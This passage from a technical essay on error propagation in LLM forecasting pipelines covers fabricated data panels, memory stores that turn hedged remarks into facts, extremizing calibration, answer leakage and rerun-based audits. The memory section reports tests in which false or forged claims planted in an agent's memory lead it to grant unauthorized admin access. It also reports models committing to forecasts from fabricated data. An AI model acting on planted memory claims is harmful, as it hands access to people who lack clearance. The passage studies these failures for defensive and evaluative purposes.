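An entirely fabricated panel had almost the same effect as a real one, with a difference of 0.8 percentage points (90% confidence interval −4.5 to +2.7). Aggarwal describes the 24.5% as the result with no panel, but the thin version still included the price, its seven-day change, an indicator of recent momentum and a measure of trading volume. An earlier experiment with 40 other cases did test the question with no data. Commitment was 6.5% in that condition, 14.8% with two prices and 54.0% with a full panel.

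The models didn't accept just any data, since commitment fell to 3.5% when the panel in the 40-case experiment visibly belonged to a different asset. They could also read the panels, and were right 99.9% of the time on questions that the data did answer, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value.

The averages combine models that behaved very differently, so the effect isn't a general property of language models. Three Claude models account for most of it. Together they committed in 1.4% of cases with the thin panel and in 40.3% with either the real or the fully fabricated panel. In the main comparison, three other models nearly always committed and four never did, although one of those four produced mostly unreadable output. The effect was weak in the remaining two.

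The amount of data shown also seems to matter. In a separate test with seven models and 16 cryptocurrency cases, commitment was 0% with no indicators, 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, confidence was likewise higher when there were more irrelevant passages.

But commitment is different from confidence. In the 40-case experiment, commitment rose by 48 percentage points between the bare question and the full panel, while the average distance of the stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. A forecasting pipeline usually has to output a number, and 0.55 is reasonable for something close to a coin flip. Aggarwal counts such an answer as a failure because the model could have told its client that nobody knew. With the full panel, the models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.281, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would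 have scored by always answering 50%.

The models could apparently recognize that the question was unpredictable, but they often committed to an answer anyway. When Aggarwal instructed them to first classify whether the question was knowable, they labeled it unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel. That instruction reduced commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6%.

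For the deliveries forecast, the useful questions are what the row measures and how likely the model is to have misread it. Asking whether the question is knowable wouldn't fix the forecast, because a firm's deliveries are knowable and a correct row would have been good evidence.

### How a tentative remark becomes a fact

People often indicate how far to trust a statement with words such as "probably", "I think" or "someone mentioned". If those words are lost before a later step in a pipeline, the input to that step no longer shows that the statement may be wrong. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that software for storing an agent's memories can remove these words.

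A long-running agent can't keep every conversation in its prompt, so some developers use a memory product that extracts and stores facts from conversations, then retrieves them when they seem relevant. Kwon tested two such products, mem0 and LangMem, with ten tentative remarks that a user called Alice had become an administrator. Both products rewrote all ten as definite statements. For example, mem0 turned "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" into "Alice's clearance is admin". A simpler store that kept the original sentences rewrote none of them that way.

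Kwon then measured how much the wording of a false claim affected an agent that decided whether to grant Alice access. Alice had only viewer clearance. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini, saw the claim worded in different ways.

| Claim in the agent's memory | Requests wrongly granted, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a user's statement | 47% to 81% |
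| The same, with a forged attribution to the official records | 81% |
| Alice is "probably" an admin | 0% to 40% |
| "Rumor has it" that Alice is an admin | 0% to 40% |
| Alice's admin status is "recorded but never verified" | 0% to 1% |

The 81% depends on the mix of requests in the test, so the comparison between rows is more informative than the number. Firmly worded claims usually had the same effect whether they came from an unnamed user or appeared to come from the official records. Hedged wording reduced the error sharply, though not for every model or every hedge. Most models treated "reportedly" almost like a plain statement, which is a problem for pipelines that read the news.

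The word "probably" gives a rough value of $r$ in the formula, and rewriting the sentence without it sets $r$ to zero. Suppose one agent in the deliveries example writes "the header is missing, but this row probably counts deliveries". If the memory keeps only "the firm's deliveries were" and the number, every later agent starts from 0.75 with no sign that anything is missing. Murphy's forecaster, which rewrites its record at every step, has a place for open questions in that record, but the doubt is still lost if the model leaves it out of the next version.

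The same thing can happen to a statement that was true at first. Kwon wrote conversations in which Alice started as an administrator but later lost that status. When the conversation mentioned the change, both products updated the record and the agent never granted more than it should have. When the change happened outside the conversation, the products kept the old claim as a definite fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. A delivery target that the firm has since cut could remain in a pipeline's memory in the same way.

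Warnings added afterwards were a poor substitute for the original wording. In a test with mem0, labelling the claim "unverified" reduced wrongly granted requests from 72% to between 28% and 52%. Telling the agent not to trust its memory eliminated nearly all wrong decisions, but the agent then referred every request to a human, including those where the memory was correct.

These tests are small and constructed. The study of outdated claims used only four conversations per condition, and the percentages describe those cases, not how often the problem occurs in practice. The tests do show that the products can remove a hedge and that wording alone can change a decision. Keeping the hedge wouldn't protect against a confident lie that someone had planted.

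Checking a second source did work. When Kwon let the agent check an accurate staff directory, the three models in that test made every decision correctly, without referring any to a human. The directory was accurate by design, and a real one could contain errors. Even an imperfect second source justifies more confidence if its errors are independent of the first source's. Suppose two such sources each have a one-in-five chance of being wrong about the firm's deliveries. The chance that both are right is 0.64, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.04. If they agree, the probability that they are wrong is at most 0.04/0.68, or about 6%, and the ceiling on the forecast rises from 0.86 to about 0.96. If one source copied the other, the ceiling stays at 0.86.

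## How a calibration step can enlarge a data error

A calibration step often adjusts a pipeline's raw forecast using only the forecast's value. The AIA Forecaster's step moves every probability further from 0.5, which improves its scores on average. But if bad data have put a forecast on the wrong side of 0.5, the adjustment makes it more confident and less accurate.

### Platt scaling and extremizing

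John Platt described the standard method in 1999 as a way to turn a classifier's scores into probabilities. The version most forecasting systems use multiplies the log odds of a raw forecast $p$ by a slope $a$ and adds a constant $b$:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Taking the exponential of both sides gives the rule for odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{b}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a}$$

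With a constant of zero, a slope of 2 squares the odds, so a forecast of 0.75 (3 to 1) becomes 0.90 (9 to 1). A nonzero constant multiplies all the odds by the same factor, which helps if a model's probabilities are generally too high or too low.

Developers usually choose the $a$ and $b$ that make the known outcomes of past forecasts most probable. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) notes an advantage of working with log odds: a slope of 1 and a constant of 0 leave already calibrated forecasts unchanged.

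Extremizing is Platt scaling with a slope above 1 and no constant. Solving for the new probability gives

$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

A forecast of 0.5 stays where it is. Every other forecast moves away from 0.5, and none crosses it.

Alur and colleagues show that an older way of combining forecasts also amounts to Platt scaling, applied to the geometric mean of the forecasts' odds. The method averages the forecasts' log odds, which is equivalent to taking that geometric mean, and multiplies the average by a constant. The AIA Forecaster instead scales a single probability, which lets the supervisor revise the forecast first.

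### Why developers use it

Suppose a model's forecasts have only 58% of the log odds that its evidence justifies. Multiplying the log odds by 1/0.58, or about $\sqrt{3}$, corrects this. If the evidence justifies a probability of 0.85, the raw forecast would be 0.73, and the correction would restore it to 0.85.

Alur and colleagues found hedging of this kind in their agents' reasoning. One question was whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. Because the record had stood for 14 years, the model calculated about a 0.13% chance that it would be broken in any given week. It then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. The record was not broken, and a slope of $\sqrt{3}$ would have raised the forecast from 97% to 99.8%.

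Another reason to extremize applies when a system averages several forecasters. Suppose two analysts start from even odds, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that doubles the odds. Each answers 0.67, and so does their average, but the two pieces together justify odds of 4 to 1, or 0.80. A slope of 2 turns 0.67 into 0.80. This argument only works if the analysts have different evidence. If ten agents read the same headerless fragment, they have one piece of evidence between them, and their agreement doesn't justify a more extreme forecast.

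On 498 ForecastBench questions, the average of the AIA Forecaster's agents had a Brier score of 0.1140, and calibrating it with a fixed slope of $\sqrt{3}$ reduced the score to 0.1076. This improvement was about 70% as large as the one from the best search method on the same benchmark, and it required almost no extra computation. Alur and colleagues also tried changing the prompt to reduce hedging, but this mostly didn't work.

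The AIA Forecaster uses a slope of $\sqrt{3}$, taken from Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden's 2022 work on combining experts' forecasts, to avoid fitting the slope to its own test. Fitting it to the other questions in the same benchmark would have given a slightly better score, 0.1071. Fitting it on a different benchmark gave 0.1104, so a slope fitted elsewhere did worse than the fixed one. The best single slope for the AIA Forecaster, chosen with the outcomes known, was 2.27. For the superforecasters' median forecasts it was 1.72, so people's combined forecasts can be too cautious as well.

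### The cost of a misread row

A slope of $\sqrt{3}$ lowers the deliveries forecast on correct data from 0.30 to 0.19, which is an improvement because the firm missed its target. But the same slope raises the forecast based on the misread row from 0.75 to 0.87. The misreading multiplies the odds by 7 before calibration and by $7^{\sqrt{3}}$, or about 29, afterwards.

| Slope | Forecast on correct data | Forecast from misread row | Effect of the misreading on the odds | Brier score, correct data | Brier score, misread row |
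|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 2.6 to 1 | 0.157 | 0.402 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.30 | 0.75 | 7 to 1 | 0.090 | 0.563 |
| $\sqrt{3}$ | 0.19 | 0.87 | 29 to 1 | 0.035 | 0.757 |
| 2.27 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 83 to 1 | 0.016 | 0.853 |

The 0.87 is also above 0.86, the highest estimate that a figure with a one-in-five chance of being wrong could justify, even if the figure looked conclusive.

Whether extremizing is worth it depends on how often the data are bad. It reduces the Brier score by 0.055 in the good case and increases it by 0.195 in the bad one. If a share $c$ of all cases were like the bad one and the rest were like the good one, extremizing would pay as long as

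$$(1-c)\times 0.055 > c \times 0.195$$

which means that $c$ must be below about 22%.

That threshold is probably too high, because it assumes that the answer is always no. If $\sqrt{3}$ is the right correction for hedging, events with a raw forecast of 0.30 on correct data should happen about 19% of the time. For an event with probability $q$, the expected Brier score of a forecast $p$ is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. With $q$ at 0.19, extremizing improves the expected score by only 0.013 when the data are correct and worsens it by 0.150 when they are bad. It therefore stops improving the average score once about 8% of cases have bad data.

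Neither figure is an estimate for a real pipeline, since data errors vary in size and direction. If bad data had moved the deliveries forecast only from 0.30 to 0.45, extremizing would have moved it back to 0.41 and improved its score. On any single question, extremizing helps if the forecast is on the correct side of 0.5 and hurts if it isn't. Alur and colleagues make the same point about their own system. Their average score improved despite any data errors, so the gains outweighed the losses on those questions.

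### When the error grows

On the log-odds scale, the slope multiplies the difference between a corrupted forecast and the correct one, so a slope above 1 enlarges the error and a slope below 1 shrinks it. The constant shifts both forecasts equally, so it doesn't change the difference.

On the probability scale, the effect depends on where the forecasts are. The table shows how much the same false 7-to-1 evidence changes the forecast from different starting points, before and after extremizing with a slope of $\sqrt{3}$.

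| Raw forecast on correct data | Change caused by the false evidence | The same change after extremizing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.22 | +0.14 |
| 0.30 | +0.45 | +0.68 |
| 0.50 | +0.375 | +0.47 |
| 0.90 | +0.08 | +0.02 |

For small errors, the boundary follows from the derivative:

$$\frac{dp'}{dp} = a\,\frac{p'(1-p')}{p(1-p)}$$

With a slope of $\sqrt{3}$, calibration enlarges small errors in raw forecasts between about 0.24 and 0.76 and shrinks them outside that range. An error near 0 or 1 has little room to grow on the probability scale. But extremizing is also most useful in the middle range. Alur and colleagues found that the largest improvements came from raw forecasts of 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8.

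*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) measures this enlargement, although for inconsistent forecasts rather than bad data. It applied a slope of $\sqrt{3}$ to the average forecasts of another group of models. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, and extremizing raised the squared error on this test by 61%. For example, if a system gives an event 0.60 and its opposite 0.55, the total is 1.15. Extremizing changes these to 0.67 and 0.59, which raises the total to 1.25. Results on a similar test for sets of several mutually exclusive outcomes improved by 5%, perhaps because many of those probabilities were small enough for extremizing to shrink the errors.

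The Brier score in that experiment also worsened, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. A slope that suits the AIA Forecaster can therefore be wrong for another system. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) found that their models' raw forecasts were overconfident, not hedged. The models were mostly small or older ones answering from memory, one forecast at a time. Averaging may explain part of the difference, because it pulls conflicting forecasts towards the middle, which a steep slope can correct.

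Murphy tested a method that can only reduce the slope. It averages the log odds of five runs and multiplies the result by a number no greater than 1, which shrinks as the runs' forecasts diverge. This improved the Brier score on 113 Metaculus questions by making confident mistakes less extreme. On ForecastBench, the best setting was no reduction. In the deliveries example, the method would help if only some of the runs read the fragment, because their forecasts would differ. If all of them read it, they would all forecast 0.75 and the method would not change the error.

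### Why one curve can't separate good forecasts from bad

Platt scaling adjusts a forecast using only its probability, so it gives the same output for a 0.75 based on a complete table as for a 0.75 based on a misread fragment. Fitting the curve to more past outcomes could make it more precise, but the input still wouldn't show which kind of data produced the forecast.

Fitting the curve to past outcomes at least allows for the usual rate of bad data. Suppose 90% of a pipeline's 0.75 forecasts rest on good data, and those events happen 87% of the time. The other 10% rest on misread figures, and those events happen 19% of the time. Overall, 80% of the events happen, so a well-fitted curve changes 0.75 to 0.80. That is lower than the 0.87 from the fixed slope and right on average, but it is too low for the forecasts based on good data and far too high for those based on misread figures.

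The calibration curve also stops being right on average if the rate of bad data changes. If a website's redesign makes the pipeline lose more table headers, and the share of 0.75 forecasts based on misread figures rises from 10% to 30%, only 67% of the events given that forecast will happen. The curve will still return 0.80 until someone refits it.

An increasing calibration curve cannot change the order of the forecasts. A forecast of 0.75 based on corrupted data stays above a forecast of 0.60 based on sound data, even if its event is much less likely. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) recalibrated seven models with Platt scaling. Their calibration error fell, but their forecasts ranked the cases about as well as before.

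Extremizing can also cancel an allowance the model has already made for bad data. Suppose the model assigns a one-in-five chance that the row doesn't count deliveries and lowers its forecast from 0.75 to 0.66. Extremizing raises the 0.66 to 0.76, cancelling the whole reduction. The curve was meant to remove excessive caution, but it applies the same adjustment when the caution reflects justified doubt about the data.

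If the slope is right for ordinary hedging, the pipeline should extremize the two possible forecasts before averaging them, which gives 0.8 × 0.87 + 0.2 × 0.19 = 0.73. The order makes a larger difference when a figure looks conclusive. In that case, averaging first gives 0.86, which extremizing raises to 0.96, while extremizing first gives 0.84.

### Curves that use more information

A calibration step can do better if it receives more than the probability. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) argues that a single Platt curve can't account for features of individual cases, and fits separate curves to clusters of similar cases.

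Murphy's forecaster, BLF, uses a compromise that he calls hierarchical calibration. All questions share a slope and a constant, but each question source $s$, such as Polymarket or the economic database FRED, also has its own offset $\delta_s$:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b + \delta_s$$

The fitting procedure penalises large offsets, so a source's curve moves far from the shared curve only when there is enough evidence. Separate offsets help when sources have very different base rates. For example, the answer was almost never yes in one group of questions about whether conflict events would rise tenfold. A forecast near zero was correct for these questions, but a single curve fitted to all the sources could pull it towards the middle.

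The table shows Murphy's results on the Brier Index, where higher is better. The single-prompt version has no search or other tools.

| System | Uncalibrated | One curve | Curve with source offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLF, with market prices and base rates | 73.4 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| BLF, without them | 69.4 | 69.4 | 69.3 |
| Single prompt, with market prices and base rates | 65.3 | 65.1 | 68.0 |
| Single prompt, without them | 63.8 | 63.8 | 64.6 |

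In these overall scores, the hierarchical method shows a benefit only for the single-prompt system, although Murphy writes that it beats a single curve in every setting. None of the overall changes for BLF was statistically significant. Calibration seems to have had less to correct once the forecaster could retrieve good data for each question.

The offsets depend on where the question came from, so they wouldn't correct specifically for a table without a header. A pipeline could use the same formula with an offset for figures that lack a header. In the deliveries example, an offset of −1.95 would bring 0.75 back to 0.30. But an offset moves every forecast in its group in the same direction, so if half of the misread figures made forecasts too high and half made them too low, the best offset might be close to zero. The group would then need its own, lower slope.

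More detailed calibration curves can also fail in more ways. Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, tested a rule-based system that chose a forecasting method for each type of question. He fitted calibration curves to ForecastBench questions from July 2024 and applied them to questions from October 2025. The system's Brier score worsened from 0.1846 without calibration to 0.1882 with one curve and 0.2004 with separate curves for the sources. Murphy fitted the curve for each question to other questions from the same two dates, only two weeks apart, so his test shows that source offsets can help when conditions stay the same. Wang's results show that they can make forecasts worse when conditions change.

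Dai and colleagues saw a similar failure when they applied a calibration curve fitted on two forecasting platforms to questions from a third. Their version of Platt scaling applies the slope to the probability rather than to its log odds. When they fitted and tested it on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, it reduced the expected calibration error of the model Qwen3-32B from 0.111 to 0.079. On questions from Kalshi, which were mostly about finance, the same correction raised the error from 0.097 to 0.148.

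### Scaling to a reference value

Some calibration steps bring estimates into line with a known value instead of past outcomes. For example, a pipeline might estimate a firm's deliveries in three regions and then scale the estimates so that they add up to the firm's published total, $R$:

$$y_i' = y_i \times \frac{R}{\sum_j y_j}$$

Suppose the raw regional estimates are 25,000, 14,000 and 1,000 units, which add up to 40,000, and the published total is 48,000. The calibration step multiplies each estimate by 1.2, giving 30,000, 16,800 and 1,200. If the pipeline misreads the total as 480,000, it multiplies them by 12 instead, and every regional figure comes out ten times too large.

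When a calibration step scales regional estimates to match a reference total, a tenfold error in that total carries through in full to every estimate, even if the raw estimates were perfect. A tenfold error in one region's raw estimate would instead distort how the total is divided among the regions. The results of using a wrong total still look consistent because they add up to that total and the regions keep their usual shares.

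Financial forecasts can use a reference value that changes daily. In a study of next-day market risk, Mohanty (2026), in *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting*, started from the volatility that option prices imply. The baseline forecast of the next day's variance was

$$h_t = q_t\,e^{c}, \qquad q_t = \left(\frac{IV_t}{\sqrt{252}}\right)^2$$

where $IV_t$ is an index of implied annual volatility, 252 is the number of trading days in a year, and $c$ is a constant fitted to past data. If $q_t$ is ten times too large, so is the forecast. If the index itself is ten times too large, the forecast is a hundred times too large, because the formula squares it.

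The fitted constant can cancel a consistent error in the data. If every past value of $q_t$ was ten times too large, fitting lowers $e^c$ to a tenth of its proper value, and the forecasts are right as long as the error stays the same. If the provider switches from percentages to decimals after the fitting period, or corrects a long-standing unit error without telling anyone, the change will distort every later forecast.

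A reference value can also be stale. Many ForecastBench questions ask whether a series, such as a share price, will be higher on a future date than on the day of the forecast. Murphy points out that the value given in the question may date from when the question was written. Suppose a share cost $100 then and costs $110 now, and its price on the future date has a standard deviation of $10 around today's price. The chance that it ends above $110 is about 50%, but a forecaster that compares it with the stale $100 would estimate 84%. One question can cover up to eight future dates, and the forecaster would make the same mistake for all of them. BLF avoids this by retrieving the series itself.

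### Faulty calibration data

A calibration step fitted to wrong data can damage forecasts that rest on good evidence. Dai and colleagues tested this with their Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, a small language model that reads a question and another model's forecast and produces a distribution over possible probabilities. The mean of that distribution is the corrected forecast. The calibrator learns from past outcomes and from the distribution of people's forecasts, using individual forecasts from Metaculus and price histories from Polymarket.

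The researchers corrupted the human forecasts during training but left the outcomes correct. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts, which had a Brier score of 0.146 and an ECE of 0.104 before any correction.

| Human forecasts used in training | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 0.126 | 0.036 |
| None (outcomes only) | 0.127 | 0.030 |
| A quarter replaced with random numbers | 0.131 | 0.084 |
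| Half replaced with random numbers | 0.144 | 0.138 |
| All moved halfway to 0.5 | 0.157 | 0.174 |
| All moved away from 0.5 by half their distance from it | 0.125 | 0.032 |
| All raised by 0.1 | 0.137 | 0.109 |
| All lowered by 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.030 |

With half the human forecasts replaced by noise, the calibrator barely improved the Brier score over using no calibrator, and it made the calibration error worse. With the human forecasts moved halfway to 0.5, both measures were worse than with no calibrator.

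Two of the corruptions did no harm because about 83% of the events in the test questions didn't happen, so training that pushed forecasts towards zero often improved the score. The same corruptions might be harmful on questions with more even outcomes. Dai and colleagues describe the corruptions as stress tests, since the real human forecasts were much more accurate than the models'.

Wrongly recorded outcomes would instead make the corrected forecasts too cautious. If a tenth of the recorded outcomes were reversed at random, events with a true frequency of 87% would appear to happen only 80% of the time, and the fitted slope would be too low.

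Leaked answers tend to make the calibration step exaggerate forecasts. Developers often calibrate a forecaster on questions about past events, which requires hiding everything published after the forecast date. If some answers leak, the forecaster is right more often in the test than it will be in use. Suppose that its 0.75 forecasts are perfectly calibrated without leaks, but that a tenth of those in the test contain a leaked hint and always come true. The observed frequency is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.775. To match it, the calibration slope, which multiplies the forecast's log-odds, has to be about 1.13 when it should be 1. The pipeline then applies this slope to real forecasts made without leaks, including those based on corrupted data, and makes them too extreme.

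*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways answers can leak. A search limited to dates before October 2024 returned a page about the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October. The choice of questions can also give away an answer. For example, a question written in 2021 might ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a 2025 test includes that question with a known answer, the answer must be no.

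At least 3.8% of the questions in a benchmark that Danny Halawi and colleagues published in 2024 had this kind of flaw. Alur and colleagues used the same benchmark for the fitted slope that scored 0.1104, worse than the fixed slope's 0.1076. Leakage could have contributed to the worse score, but so could ordinary differences between the two sets of questions.

The practical effect of leakage is less clear. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the forecast date. When they removed every forecast that a judging model had flagged, the Brier score changed only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. A harsher test, which replaced the forecast with 0.5 on any question with at least five flags, gave a score of 0.1166. If leaks had produced much of the system's apparent skill, these changes should have been larger.

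This is good evidence about the average score but weaker evidence about a fitted slope, because the researchers ran both tests before any statistical correction and didn't refit a slope without the leaks. A manual check of 502 search records also showed that the judge caught 16 leaks and missed 9. The AIA Forecaster has some protection because its slope is fixed at $\sqrt{3}$, a number taken from elsewhere that leaks in its own tests can't change.

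The rate of leakage can also be much higher with another model. When Alur and colleagues ran their pipeline with OpenAI's open model OSS-120b, 17% of its search queries returned leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions. The model's Brier score was 0.1076, ahead of 0.1195 for the best of the six other models, but the researchers called this lead a "mirage". Fitting a slope to that run would have meant treating leaked answers as forecasting skill.

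Murphy filtered his search results with one model and audited them with another. The audit classified 21 of the 1,375 results that reached the forecaster (1.5%) as leaks. He also ran a version that could search up to the present day, which shows how much complete leakage can improve the score. Its Brier Index was 5.8 points higher than that of a version with the same market prices but no access to later information. A leakage rate of 1.5% probably adds far less, although one leaked result can settle a question.

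### Calibration that silences an input

A calibration step can also reduce an input's effect to nothing. Mohanty's study asked whether a language model's reading of the news could improve forecasts of market risk. Each trading day from 2022 to mid-2026, the model read up to 25 headlines and rated their importance for US shares from 0 to 100. Mohanty added this rating to the baseline formula:

$$h_t = q_t\,e^{c + d z_t}, \qquad z_t = \frac{\text{importance}_t - 50}{25}$$

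The weight $d$ sets how much the news affects the forecast. Mohanty fitted one weight for forecasting the next day's variance and another for forecasting the chance of an unusually large move, for funds that track the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100. The fitting used 250 days from 2022 and required each weight to be between 0 and 5, on the assumption that important news shouldn't reduce risk.

All four weights came out as exactly zero, so changing the importance rating from 0 to 100 had no effect on any forecast. Mohanty had collected 856 ratings for the later years before fitting the weights, and none of them could affect the result. The ratings cost only $16.17, but a larger study could waste much more.

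The restriction to positive weights caused the failure. When Mohanty allowed negative weights, all four weights became negative. This isn't evidence that important news calms markets, because the rating covered the next one to five trading days while the forecasts covered only the next day, and option prices may already have reflected the news. The negative weights restored the input's influence but didn't improve any of the four forecasts. A count of headlines improved one forecast and made two others worse.

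There was no data error here, but the result is relevant because an input that doesn't affect the forecast can't pass on errors or correct information. Replacing all 856 ratings with random numbers would have left the forecasts the same. So if the news data were corrected and the forecast didn't change, that wouldn't show whether the original data were right.

Noisy data can partly silence an input too. In ordinary linear regression with one input, random errors in that input reduce its fitted weight by the factor

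$$\frac{\text{variance of the true values}}{\text{variance of the true values} + \text{variance of the errors}}$$

If errors account for half of the variance in an input, the fitted weight on that input is half what it would be with clean data. The lower weight may be sensible while the data stay noisy, but it remains too low after someone repairs the source. Platt scaling can likewise reduce the weight on an entire forecast. If the fitted slope is zero, every question gets the same probability, whatever the evidence.

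Mohanty proposes a sensitivity check before anyone pays for more data. After fitting the model, the researcher holds the other inputs $x$ fixed, varies the input $s$ that is under test, and records the largest change in the forecast $f$:

$$D = \max_{x,\,s,\,s'} \left| f(x,s) - f(x,s') \right|$$

The other inputs should come from days with low, middling and high risk. The tested values should include the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the input, as well as its extremes. The researcher sets a minimum meaningful change, $\delta$, in advance. If $D$ is zero, the input has no effect, and if it is below $\delta$, the effect is too small to be worth testing. In either case the researcher stops or switches to a fallback chosen beforehand. The check needs no later outcomes, and it would have stopped this study before the 856 ratings were collected. An input that passes can change the forecast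 but may not improve it.

The same calculation can show how exposed a pipeline is to a data error. In the deliveries example, changing the row's label from production to deliveries moves the raw forecast by 0.45 and the extremized forecast by 0.68, so the check has to include the calibration step. The tested values also have to include plausible mistakes, because percentiles of past data wouldn't show the effect of a figure that is in the wrong unit and a hundred times larger than any previous value.

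## How an audit separates bad data from bad reasoning

To find out why a forecast went wrong, an auditor changes one part of the pipeline, reruns the pipeline and compares the results. The auditor can use the record of the original run to decide what to change, but only the rerun shows whether that change affects the forecast.

### Running an audit

The auditor starts by saving the full trace: the exact question, every prompt and search query, the raw text that each search returned, the model's version and settings, and the probability before and after calibration. The raw text is necessary because a summary can hide the error. In the deliveries example, the model's notes would label the number "deliveries", and only the raw fragment would show that the header was missing. The auditor also needs the saved search results for the rerun, because the outcome is usually public by the time of an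 audit and a live search could find the firm's published deliveries.

The auditor next checks each decisive input, meaning one whose removal or correction would noticeably change the forecast, against its source. The respiratory infections forecast came with 212 sources, most of which probably had little influence on the 7%. The auditor can find the influential ones by removing each item and rerunning the estimate, but has to remove all copies of a report together. If five websites reprint the same wrong figure, deleting one changes little because the other four remain. For each decisive figure, the auditor then opens the original document and compares the number, the quantity it measures, the unit, the date and the firm.

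The auditor then makes the smallest possible correction to the input and reruns the pipeline. Restoring the header is a fair correction, but adding a note that production isn't the same as deliveries would do part of the model's reasoning for it. The corrected text should also stay where the original was, in the search result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers moved identical false claims between a model's own reasoning and messages from users, tools or memory. The move alone changed the models' correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. Supplying the header in a user's message might therefore have a different effect from restoring it in the table.

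The missing header may also have influenced later searches. If the auditor lets the agent search again after the correction, the rerun measures the header's total effect. Rerunning only the final estimate, with the later search results unchanged, measures the direct effect. Suppose a full rerun gives 0.30 and a rerun of the final estimate alone gives 0.38. Then 0.37 of the 0.45 error comes directly from the misread row, and 0.08 comes from the searches it led to. New queries have no saved results, so a full rerun needs a frozen archive of documents from before the forecast date.

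Correcting the data doesn't show whether the model should have noticed the error. To test that, the auditor gives the uncorrected inputs to an analyst or a different model without revealing the outcome.

| Do corrected inputs fix the forecast? | Does another reasoner do well with the original inputs? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Data failure that was hard to detect |
| Yes | Yes | Data failure that the pipeline could have caught |
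| No | Yes | Reasoning failure |
| No | No | Reasoning error that both share, an input error the auditor hasn't found, or bad luck |

In the deliveries example, the careful analyst answers 0.40 from the same fragment, so the pipeline could have caught most of the error. A second language model is a weaker test than an analyst, because models often make the same mistakes. If it also answers 0.75, the fragment may not contain enough information to reveal the error, or both models may have failed to take the headers into account.

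Switching off the calibration step requires no new model runs, because the trace already contains the raw probability. For the misread row, calibration raised that probability from 0.75 to 0.87.

The auditor also has to repeat each version, including the unchanged one, because the same pipeline can output different probabilities from the same inputs. If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of

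$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With a standard deviation of 0.10 and ten runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.045, so a fall from 0.75 to 0.30 is unmistakable. A fall of 0.05 would need about 32 runs of each version to reach twice its standard error. Yes-or-no results are noisier. If a corrected pipeline fails eight times out of eight, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval.

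Repeating one prompt many times doesn't reveal how much the result depends on that prompt. Suppose that rewording the instructions shifts the average forecast with a standard deviation of 0.08, on top of the 0.10 between runs. With $P$ prompts and $n$ runs of each, the standard error of the overall average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08^2}{P} + \frac{0.10^2}{Pn}}$$

Fifty runs of one prompt give a standard error of 0.081, while ten runs of each of five prompts give 0.038 for the same amount of computation. The choice of model adds variation in the same way. Variation across prompts and models matters a great deal for a general claim, such as that language models can't handle headerless tables, but less for explaining one failure of a pipeline whose prompt and model never change.

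### Splitting the loss between data and calibration

Reruns with and without the header, each scored before and after calibration, give four Brier losses for the deliveries forecast:

| | Uncalibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct data | 0.090 | 0.035 |
| Misread row | 0.563 | 0.757 |

The loss rises by 0.667 from the top left to the bottom right. Write $L_{00}$ for the loss with correct data and no calibration, $L_{10}$ for the misread row alone, $L_{01}$ for calibration alone and $L_{11}$ for both. The rise then has three parts:

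$$\begin{aligned}
\text{data alone} &= L_{10}-L_{00} = 0.473\\
\text{calibration alone} &= L_{01}-L_{00} = -0.055\\
\text{joint effect} &= L_{11}-L_{10}-L_{01}+L_{00} = 0.250
\end{aligned}$$

The joint effect is the amount by which calibration increases the loss caused by bad data. Calibration lowers the loss by 0.055 when the data are correct and raises it by 0.195 when they aren't, so the joint effect is 0.250. (The rounded parts add up to 0.668.)

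An auditor who wants to divide the whole rise between the two causes has to decide what to do with the joint effect. Introducing the causes one at a time gives all of it to whichever comes last:

| Order | Due to data | Due to calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Misread row, then calibration | 0.473 | 0.195 |
| Calibration, then misread row | 0.722 | −0.055 |
| Average of the two | 0.597 | 0.070 |

The averages in the bottom row are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. For each possible order of the causes, one records how much the loss rises when cause $i$ joins the set $S$ of causes that came before it. The Shapley value is the average over all $n!$ orders:

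$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[L(S\cup\{i\})-L(S)\big]$$

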